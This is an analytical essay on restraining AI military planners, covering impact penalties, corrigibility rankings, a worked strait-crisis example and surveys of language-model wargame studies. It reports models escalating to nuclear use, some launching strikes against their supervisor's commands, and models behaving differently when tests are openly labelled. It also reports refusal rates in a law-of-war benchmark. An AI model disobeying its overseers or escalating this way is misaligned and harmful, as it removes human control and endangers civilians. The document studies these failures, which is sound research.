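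Most of this change came from the models giving much less weight to success and support, and less weight to dead soldiers, rather than from greater concern for civilians. The effect of civilian victims rose slightly, if at all. Civilian victims had about two and a half times the effect of military victims with the ordinary prompt, and about seven times with the extra sentence.

The UN Charter forbids a war to change another government's policy, however few people would die, because such a war is not self-defence. A leader who obeyed the Charter would have answered zero to all 32 versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came close to this with the extra sentence, which lowered its average from 26.8 to 0.06. With the ordinary prompt, the models treated a good enough forecast as partial justification for an unlawful war.

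The experiment can't supply a value for p, because "high" civilian losses could mean a thousand people or a million, and the models were judging a whole war instead of a single attack. But it does show a problem for anyone who wants to check how much harm a planner will accept for a given advantage before using it. If the wording makes it clear that the planner is being tested, it may accept a different amount of harm in the field. Chupilkin recommends comparing openly labelled tests with less obvious ones. A government could also keep the penalty weight in a separate program, where the wording of a prompt could not change it, although the language model's estimates of advantage and harm might still shift.

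### Adjusting the weight after each loss

If nobody can say what the right price is, a planner could start with a guess and correct it. Overman and Bayati do this with the rule

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here λₜ is the penalty weight at decision t, and ℓₜ is the loss observed after that decision, from 0 for no violation to 1 for a full one. The designer chooses α, the tolerable average loss, and η, which sets how fast the weight changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.95 and each clean decision lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 clean decisions to offset one full violation. In the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, adjusting the weight this way kept the rate of ethical violations close to the chosen targets.

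With this method, a government has to decide how often it will tolerate a violation, which it might be able to do. Experts no longer have to say how much advantage a life is worth, a question they can't answer. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the situations, but only if a high enough weight would make the planner's actions safe. A cautious option was always available in the text adventures, but a force under attack may not have one.

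War also makes the losses hard to observe. The worst ones are rare, and the rule keeps lowering the weight during quiet periods. With α at 0.01 and η at 1, a planner that made 1,000 decisions a day would lower the weight by 10 on each day without a reported violation. The rule lets the weight fall below zero, which would reward the planner for departing from the cautious action. A designer could prevent that by setting a minimum of zero without weakening the guarantee, but a planner whose weight had fallen to zero would have no restraint left when it faced its first dangerous decision.

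Reports of losses also come late. Almost nine months after the missile hit the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A planner that waited for official confirmation would have kept growing less cautious during that time. Retaliation may also follow dozens of attacks, which makes it hard to identify the decision that caused the loss, as the rule requires.

Even a prompt inquiry may not settle what happened. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired two guided bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing, and killed at least ten people. NATO said that the train had appeared less than a second before the first bomb hit. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, argued that the crew had had considerably longer. The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that nobody had aimed at the train, but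 its members could not agree on whether firing the second bomb had been reckless. Their disagreement leaves open whether ℓ for that decision should be 0, 1 or something in between.

To use the rule in war, a government would need an independent body that reported civilian harm and escalation quickly, and a policy for unresolved reports. One cautious policy would be to stop lowering the weight while a credible report was unresolved. Because the loss can be a fraction, the planner could also count such a report as a loss of 0.5 and correct the figure later. The planner could not accept the enemy's reports unchecked, since an enemy could then invent losses until the planner stopped fighting.

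It would also help to count smaller, more frequent failures, such as a strike on a target that nobody had rechecked or an aircraft that crossed a forbidden line. The weight could then rise before the first disaster. This relies on the small failures having the same causes as the large ones.

### Ranking caution above the task

Another approach ranks caution above reward, so that no amount of reward can justify a breach of caution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) scores an agent separately on five things, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact score uses a version of AUP for agents that can't see the whole situation.

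Nayebi still adds the scores together, but sets the weights far enough apart that a lower score can never outweigh a higher one. For caution and the task, the condition is

w₄ > (2B/c) × w₅.

The weight on caution is w₄ and the weight on the task is w₅. The task reward always lies between −B and B, so no decision can change it by more than 2B. The smallest penalty for an action with an impact is c. For that penalty to outweigh the largest possible gain on the task, w₄c must be greater than 2Bw₅. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, w₄ must be more than 200 times w₅.

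All this requires the task reward to have a limit. If the value of victory could grow without limit, no gap would be wide enough. Political leaders would therefore have to accept a planner whose reward for winning the war has a maximum, with even that maximum too small to justify an act that the caution score penalises.

Taken literally, this ranking would stop the planner from fighting at all. Destroying even one radar changes what the planner could do next, so it incurs some penalty. Under a strict ranking, any penalty is too much. The ranking could work in war only if the caution score ignored ordinary combat and covered only a short list of grave effects, such as the enemy losing control over its nuclear weapons or the leaders losing the power to stop the war. An ordinary penalty weight or the proportionality rule could then govern everything else.

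Turner's AUP penalises a force under attack for defending itself successfully, and one detail of Nayebi's design would help such a force. In the basic, one-round version, the agent compares the result of an action with the present situation rather than with what would follow from doing nothing. A garrison that shoots down bombers and saves a waterworks keeps its prospects close to what they were, so the penalty is small. The same comparison could also lead to interference, as in the sushi experiment, by giving a planner a reason to block an enemy's withdrawal.

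Strict ranking has an advantage over adjustable weights when losses are delayed or disputed, because the planner applies it before acting, without waiting for an inquiry. But the planner then needs accurate predictions. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, Nayebi proves only that the probability of a failure stays below a limit that rises with the size of the errors. Rare events provide little data to learn from, and there are no examples of attacks that started a nuclear war. At a failure rate of one in 100,000 decisions, a planner that made 1,000 decisions a day would fail about once every 100 days.

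An enemy might also tamper with the planner. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether a hacked agent will ever break its safety rules, but checking a limited number of steps ahead is feasible. In war, someone would have to repeat that check throughout the campaign.

The top priority, deferring to humans, might matter more than the caution score. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent always waits for a human if it can, and acts only if the human lets it. An officer who approved a strike would then decide how much harm its advantage justified, as officers do now. Having a human approve each strike is practical only for the few kinds of target where a government reserves approval for senior officials.

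## One crisis judged by each restraint

Suppose a nuclear-armed enemy is firing missiles at ships in a strait, and a government has told an AI planner to keep the strait open. The planner can hold fire, intercept the missiles, or strike the mobile battery that launches them. It can strike a remote command bunker, which directs the battery but also controls some of the enemy's nuclear forces. It can strike a gas-fired power station that supplies both the enemy's coastal radars and a city. Or it can move nuclear-capable bombers to a base nearer the enemy.

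The example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The mission reward measures how far each option opens the strait. The last three columns give the values the planner could still attain on three auxiliary goals: controlling the strait, striking deep inside enemy territory and negotiating.

| Option | Mission reward | Expected civilian deaths | Control the strait | Strike deep | Negotiate |
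|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Intercept | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Strike the battery | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Strike the bunker | 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Strike the power station | 0.7 | 60 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Move the bombers | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Striking the bunker offers the highest reward and no expected civilian deaths. It also reduces the chance of a settlement the most, because the enemy could interpret the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

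Governments consider options like these. Grif, of the civilian-protection group CIVIC, recalls that in 2026 President Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless Iran opened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours.

### The planner's choice at each penalty weight

AUP adds up the sizes of the changes in the three attainable values and divides by their total after doing nothing. If doing nothing means holding fire, that total is 10. Striking the battery raises control from 2 to 5 and lowers negotiation from 4 to 3, so its penalty is 4/10, or 0.4. The first column below gives this penalty for every option, and the other two show the penalties when one part of the design is changed.

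| Option | Gains and losses, against holding fire | Losses only, against holding fire | Gains and losses, against interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Intercept | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike the battery | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Strike the bunker | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Strike the power station | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Move the bombers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

With the penalties in the first column, the planner strikes the bunker if the penalty weight λ is below 1/3, strikes the battery if λ is between 1/3 and 4/3, and intercepts the missiles and strikes nothing if λ is between 4/3 and 3. If λ is above 3, it holds fire and lets the missiles through. It never chooses the power station or the bombers, because striking the battery earns at least as much for a smaller penalty.

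Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designer's doubt about whether the reward is right. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which works well here. An engineer who started at 4 would see the planner do nothing at first, begin intercepting just below 3, and strike the battery just below 4/3. The engineer could stop there, with λ still about four times the level at which the planner attacks the bunker.

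The calculation does not count deaths, however. The power station has a higher penalty than the battery only because bombing it would do more harm to negotiations. At a λ of 0.5, that difference lowers the power station's score by 0.05, though bombing it would cause 58 more expected deaths than bombing the battery. If the battery moved out of reach, the planner would bomb the power station, which scores 0.45 against 0.4 for the bunker. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care for someone, likewise notes that AUP protects only the agent's own options.

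### Ignoring gains

A penalty on losses alone, as in relative reachability, does not count the bombers' greater ability to strike deep, so their penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The planner then prefers the bunker at any λ up to 1.

A larger weight could partly make up for this, since the planner strikes the battery when λ is between 1 and 4. The bombers are harder to deal with, because moving them now has the same penalty as striking the battery. Suppose political leaders have forbidden all strikes, and λ is 0.5. With the full AUP penalty, interception scores 0.25 and moving the bombers scores 0.1, so the planner intercepts. If only losses count, moving the bombers scores 0.35 and interception scores 0.3, so the planner moves the bombers, which sends a nuclear signal for a slight advantage in a shipping dispute.

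### Interception as the baseline

Under the original baseline, a very cautious planner abandons the ships. A designer can avoid this by using continued interception as a defensive baseline, since Krakovna and colleagues let inaction mean following a baseline policy. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives designers a similar choice. Its formula subtracts a weighted rate of harm from the outcome, measuring harm against a reference action that the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy.

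With interception as the baseline, the total that AUP divides by is 11. Holding fire now has a small penalty and earns nothing, so it can never beat interception, and no weight makes the planner stop defending the ships. The planner strikes the battery when λ is between about 0.37 and 1.47, a range only slightly higher than before. The change therefore removes the worst effect of a high weight and changes little else. A low weight is still dangerous, because the planner strikes the bunker if λ is below 0.37.

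### When the enemy disperses

The enemy now splits the battery into single launchers and hides them. Striking either the battery or the power station would earn only 0.35, and the other numbers stay the same for simplicity. With the original baseline and a λ of 0.5, the scores change as follows.

| Option | Score before dispersal | Score after dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.25 |
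| Strike the battery | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Strike the bunker | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strike the power station | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Move the bombers | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The planner switches from the battery to the bunker, although λ is unchanged and the bunker is as dangerous a target as before. The weight had kept the planner from choosing the bunker only while a good alternative existed. Even if striking the battery carried no penalty, it would now score 0.35, less than the bunker's 0.40. A fixed weight can therefore fail to restrain the planner when a campaign goes badly, which is also when commanders are most likely to consider desperate measures.

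A λ above 2/3 would have prevented the switch, or above 0.73 with interception as the baseline. The engineer who stopped just below 4/3 would be safe, because the planner would fall back on interception. But commanders whose ships are still taking hits might find that too passive and ask for a lower weight. Before the dispersal, lowering λ made the planner strike the battery long before it would strike the bunker. Now the battery is never the best choice, so the planner would go straight from intercepting missiles to attacking a nuclear command post, without anyone seeing a milder form of the behaviour first.

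Replacing the weight with a limit on lost performance does not help. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first, then reduces side effects as long as performance falls by no more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.2, the planner could consider any option that earned at least 0.7. Before the dispersal, three options qualify, and it would choose the battery because it has the lowest penalty. Afterwards only the bunker qualifies, so the planner would have to attack it.

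### What the law decides

Lawyers must decide whether the power station is a military objective before anyone counts casualties. Schmitt (2026) applies the Article 52 test to civilian infrastructure in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. The station powers the coastal radars, so it might qualify. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) argues that plants supporting Iran's military operations can qualify because attacking them can reduce Iran's ability to strike others.

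If the mission reward is a fair measure of military advantage, the battery and the power station offer the same advantage, and Article 57(3) requires the planner to choose the battery, which endangers fewer civilians. If the battery were out of reach, the decision would depend on whether bombing the power station was proportionate. Bombing it would cause about 86 expected deaths per unit of advantage, compared with about 3 for the battery. Any limit between those figures would forbid bombing the power station but permit attacking the battery.

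After the dispersal, the expected deaths per unit of advantage double, to about 171 and 6. Attack proportionality therefore becomes harder to satisfy as an attack achieves less, whereas the AUP penalty stays the same. For the bunker, the expected deaths per unit of advantage are zero throughout, so the rule becomes no stricter. Moving the bombers is not an attack, so the rule does not apply to it.

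Article 57(3) might even steer the planner towards the bunker. Before the dispersal, the battery scored 0.7 and the bunker 0.9. If the designers had programmed the planner to treat advantages within 0.2 of each other as similar, it would have to choose the target with fewer expected deaths, which is the bunker, with none compared with two at the battery.

Self-defence proportionality is more likely to apply to the bunker and the bombers, because the test is whether the response as a whole exceeds what the defence requires. Before the dispersal, there is a good argument that attacking the bunker would be excessive, since striking the battery would protect the ships almost as well. Afterwards the argument is weaker. If the defence is meant to stop the missiles and lesser measures no longer do so, a government could argue that it needs to hit the bunker. This limit may therefore weaken at the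 same moment as the impact penalty fails.

It also matters whether anyone has to reapply the test after the dispersal. On 21 April 2026 Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, published the Trump administration's longest legal defence of its war against Iran, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*. He wrote that there is "no requirement to continually reassess" necessity and proportionality during an ongoing armed conflict (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). He added that the American operations would satisfy both principles anyway, because of the scale and continued nature of the threat.

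Another Just Security essay, on the fighting between Israel and Iran, takes a different view. It accepts that a state in an ongoing war need not justify each attack separately under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but argues that lawyers must still consider whether the most recent attacks are necessary and proportionate.

A planner built on Rubinstein's view would need to pass the test only at the start of the war, when the battery was still an easy target, and would not have to repeat it when it switched to the bunker. The other view is safer for this purpose, because the change of target would prompt a new test.

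### What orders can reserve

Rules of engagement can reserve both the bunker and the bombers for political approval, but only if someone has listed them beforehand.

Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, found that the United States, China and Russia all use some command, warning and communication systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. If an attacker hit such a system to win a conventional battle, the other side could threaten to use nuclear weapons or, less probably, use them. It could also disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, which the attacker might misread as preparation for a launch.

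Acton wrote that analysts had generally overlooked the danger to many of these systems because the systems are in space or far from the likely fighting. A target list drawn up for a battle over a strait might likewise omit the remote bunker in the example. According to Acton, managing such risks tended to fall "between the bureaucratic cracks in the Pentagon". He proposed making one senior official, probably the undersecretary of defense for policy, responsible for ensuring that war plans consider these risks. The same official could maintain the list for an AI planner.

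Kroenig and Massa think the danger is overstated. In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, they point out that states have often used weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. They also doubt that a government would fire its nuclear weapons just because it feared losing them, and think these dual-capable weapons may strengthen deterrence. More recent events give their view some support. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack.

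Kroenig and Massa's evidence is a good reason not to ban the bombers from moving. It is less reassuring about the bunker, because attacking the system that controls an enemy's nuclear forces is different from using a dual-capable weapon. Reserving the decision for an official also restricts the planner much less than a ban would. If Kroenig and Massa are right, the official can approve the request after a delay, during which the planner goes on intercepting missiles, and that delay may prevent a nuclear war if they are wrong.

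### A combination of restraints

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* applies its limit on harm first and lets the agent pursue its goal only among the options that remain. A government could organise the military restraints in the same way.

1. **Orders.** The planner sets aside the bunker and the bombers unless a political leader approves them.
2. **Law.** It rejects the power station, because the battery offers the same advantage with far fewer expected deaths.
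3. **Impact penalty.** It compares what is left (holding fire, intercepting and striking the battery) using AUP, with interception as the baseline and a λ of 0.5.

Before the dispersal, striking the battery scores 0.56 and interception 0.30, so the planner strikes the battery. Afterwards, striking the battery scores only 0.21, so the planner goes back to intercepting and can ask for permission to attack the bunker. The force can fight throughout, and someone who can consider consequences beyond the strait makes the one decision that might start a nuclear war.

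The planner needs to apply its orders before Article 57(3). If it applied the article while the bunker was still an option, the article might eliminate the battery, as explained above. The article applies "when a choice is possible", and a target that needs approval is arguably not a possible choice until it is approved. A government would want its lawyers to settle that reading before the war.

Combining every restraint in a single score could lead the planner to attack the bunker, a nuclear command post, to spare two civilians. If the score also subtracted 0.05 for each expected civilian death, the power station would lose 3 points, enough to rule it out, while the battery would lose 0.1 and the bunker nothing. With interception as the baseline and a λ of 0.5, the battery's score before the dispersal would fall from 0.56 to 0.46, below the bunker's 0.49. Nayebi gives a more general reason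 to keep some restraints separate, with a proof that no single reward function can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in every environment of a broad class.

The law and the orders account for most of the restraint in this combination, but the impact penalty still contributes. Without it, the planner would keep striking the dispersed battery, because a strike earns 0.35 and interception earns 0.30, even though each strike would be expected to kill two civilians for very little gain. The penalty is also the only one of the three restraints that applies to dangerous targets mistakenly left off the list. If a relay station with the same values as the bunker were left off, the planner at a λ of 0.5 would leave it alone at first but attack it after the dispersal. At a λ of 1, it would not attack the station either time.

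A λ of 1 would produce the right choices in this example without any list, both before and after the dispersal, but the other restraints would still be needed. If the battery moved out of reach instead of dispersing, the power station would score 0.34 and interception 0.30, so a planner with only the impact penalty would choose the power station and accept 60 civilian deaths for a gain of 0.04. The government would also have to choose λ before it knew any of these numbers.

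### What the combination would still miss

All three steps depend on the same intelligence. Suppose the database describes the bunker as an ordinary army headquarters. The orders then don't reserve it, and the law still permits the strike. The planner also predicts that the strike would harm negotiations no more than striking the battery would, so it puts that value at 3 instead of 1. At a λ of 0.5 the bunker's score rises to 0.58, and the planner attacks it on the first day. One wrong entry has defeated every restraint, as an out-of-date entry may have done at the school in Minab. A λ of 1 would still prevent the attack, though after the dispersal the margin would be only 0.26 to 0.30.

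The table also leaves out enemy retaliation. Agence France-Presse's *US-Iran fighting escalates with infrastructure targeted* (2026) reported in July that Iran had struck infrastructure in the Gulf in retaliation for a week of intensifying American strikes. If the planner expected similar retaliation for hitting the battery, it might lower its estimate of control over the strait from 5 to 3, the baseline value. This expected retaliation would again cancel a gain, reducing the penalty from 0.27 to 0.09. The mission reward might not correct this either, unless the designers had made it depend on the safety of ports outside the strait.

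The combination does not add up the results of repeated attacks. If the enemy replaced the battery every night and the planner destroyed it every morning, each strike would pass all three steps, but thirty strikes would be expected to kill 60 civilians, as many as bombing the power station. Political leaders could set a limit on total deaths, after which the planner would have to ask permission before striking again.

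Reserving a decision for a human also helps only if that person is willing to refuse. Nayebi proves that an agent can defer to a human every time and still do more harm than good. The proof that deference brings a net benefit assumes, among other things, that the human stops the agent whenever stopping it would be better. In the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, the president threatened to destroy the power plants and would also have had the final say on any request to attack them.

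## What restrains language models in simulated wars

Unlike the planner in the strait, a language model has no penalty weight that an engineer can read and change. Researchers find out what restrains a model by putting it in charge of a simulated country and recording what it does. They have tested the effects of prompts, safety training and knowledge of the law this way. None of the studies below gave a model AUP or relative reachability, so they are evidence about the alternatives to an impact penalty.

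### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one language model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only one not trained on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. This hints that ordinary safety training restrains models, though one model without it is too little evidence to be sure.

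Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions outnumbered violent ones, and that violent or nuclear outliers were rare but occurred with most of the models. They also summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not prevent this. A planner that behaved this way might attack a target reserved for political approval without asking first. The approval requirement would then work only if separate software blocked the strike.

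### A prompt to think about de-escalation

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version of the game to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to restrain than the larger ones. Each action had a score, from −2 (for steps such as opening peace talks or disarming) to 60 (for nuclear escalation).

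The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. The first summarised research on escalation in about 50 words. The second told the model to write private notes before acting on how to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted enemy responses, and the third asked for private notes on ways to de-escalate instead. The researchers also tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They ran ten games for each change.

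| Change | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Making the model think about de-escalation before every move greatly reduced escalation, while telling it about the dangers of escalation had little effect. Without either change, the model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six nuclear actions in every ten games. It took none when made to think about de-escalation. Its escalation scores still rose over the course of the games, but they averaged 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 when it was not made to think about de-escalation.

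Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. This is a serious gap for a military planner, because a restraint has to leave the force able to fight. Disarming earns one of the best scores on their scale, so a country could appear restrained while giving up everything it was supposed to defend. The gridworld tests of AUP recorded success as well as side effects, which made it possible to detect overcautious agents.

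The notes that mentioned the country's aims cut the escalation score only half as much as the notes on de-escalation alone. The de-escalation notes may have stopped the model from using force that served no purpose, or they may have made it neglect the country's aims. The scores fit either explanation. A better test would record both escalation and success at several strengths of restraint, so that a government could see how much success it gives up to reduce escalation.

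### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne recorded who won each of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. They chose at the same time.

The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but the program gave each option a value, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating one to three options higher than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

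In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include threats of strategic attack, which rank higher than tactical use even though no weapon is fired, so the true rate of nuclear use may be lower. The table shows how often each model reached three levels, and how often it beat a different model.

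| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Eight options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less violence.

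Threats did not work well either. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. In one game that Claude played against itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible. That game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict as well as deter one.

The rules of Payne's game account for some of this. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action automatically gained territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a big enough lead won the game. In a real war, escalation can bring in new enemies, as the advance towards the Yalu did, but a planner trained in this game would learn that escalating helps it win.

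Even so, the games illustrate how an enemy can exploit known restraint. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced modest actions and then carried them out. Its opponents came to expect this and escalated against it, and it lost all four games against other models, although its nuclear forces were stronger on average. When it played itself, restraint on both sides contained the crisis, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

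### What a deadline did

Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the result would stand. In these games, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game was 900, up from 175 (the value for nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. Claude escalated about as far as it did without a deadline but lost more often, partly because it misread GPT-5.2. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

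This resembles what happened to the fixed penalty weight in the strait once the missile battery dispersed. GPT-5.2 held back while it had a chance of doing tolerably well without escalating, but escalated when the alternative was certain defeat. Payne suggests, but cannot check from outside OpenAI, that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it. The stakes may have mattered as well as the time limit, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival.

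GPT-5.2 showed some restraint even in the two games where it ended up in full nuclear war. Both times, it had chosen a lower rung of the escalation ladder and an accident had pushed it to the top. In one of these games it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets" and as avoiding population centres. It apparently still limited whom it would hit, though it no longer kept to its limit on how far to escalate. Attack proportionality allows much the same combination of escalation and care for civilians. Gemini kept neither limit. In one game it threatened to launch at the enemy's cities, and in another it deliberately chose full nuclear war by turn 4.

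### The same model in different tests

Language models appear more restrained when they answer questions with no opponent and no territory to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model avoided nuclear use in more than 98% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined share for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

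GPT-5.2 took part in this benchmark too. Part of the difference from its results in Payne's games arises because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole wars. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. Since 28% is still far below GPT-5.2's 64%, the rules and pressure of the games, along with Payne's broader way of counting, must explain much of the rest.

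The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, reordering the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who disliked a planner's advice could ask again and might get a different answer. Stability alone would not be enough to prevent escalation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

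The wording also changed the results. When advising North Korea, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Telling the models that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change.

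*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a harsher test. Nine models each advised a country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, launching them would win at once, and no retaliation was possible. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. In the most revealing version, Alpha already held 55% of the resource to its rival's 10% and would win without a strike.

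In that version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run. These launches fail even the looser, purpose-based reading of self-defence proportionality, because the strike achieved nothing that Alpha needed. GPT-5.2's explanation in one run included the statement that launching had "no modeled cost". It behaved like an agent with a penalty weight of zero, which would accept any amount of harm to remove the last trace of uncertainty.

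Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. With the resource evenly split, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. But when Alpha was losing and only a launch could save it, the rate was 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Switching to Japanese restrained the model mostly when it had an alternative to launching, much as the absence of a deadline had restrained GPT-5.2.

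Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the model's reasoning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to write all its analysis in English, and in 37% when told to write it in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the ordinary English runs where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words, and in 11 of the other 17. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced both together.

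The same instruction to analyse in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so extra written reasoning does not restrain a model by itself. It helped in Elbaum and Panter's game because the model had to reason about de-escalation, whereas the prompt here gave the model nothing to reason about except winning.

GPT-5.2's results show how little one test can establish. In Payne's games, it rarely went as far as tactical nuclear use without a deadline but always did with one. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the August benchmark, but launched in 93–100% of Touchent's runs. A government that had seen only one of these results could have bought the model as a cautious planner or rejected it as reckless, depending on which result it saw.

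### Knowing the law of war

Legal tests raise a similar difficulty, because a model can know a rule without following it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models knew the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians for a significant advantage, and the correct answer is the rule of attack proportionality. Another tests whether the model knows that force in self-defence may be more intense than the attack it answers.

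Average scores ranged from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. But each question had only three options, and the correct one often repeated the rule almost word for word. A model could answer the question about 15 deaths without deciding whether 15 is too many. Johns and colleagues say that a high score does not show a model is ready for autonomous use, and that they did not test planning over long periods.

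### Applying it to a case

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, made the task more realistic. They built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Military lawyers turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations met. Five of the nine models are shown here.

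| Model | Compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, refusing to answer and obeying the law tend to rise together, and the smallest models did little of either. The paper's conclusion that the two are "completely decoupled" therefore goes too far. Among the capable models, however, refusal is a poor guide to whether a model obeys the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and broke more rules when it did answer. Refusals also depended more on a scenario's subject than on its danger. All three closed models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable.

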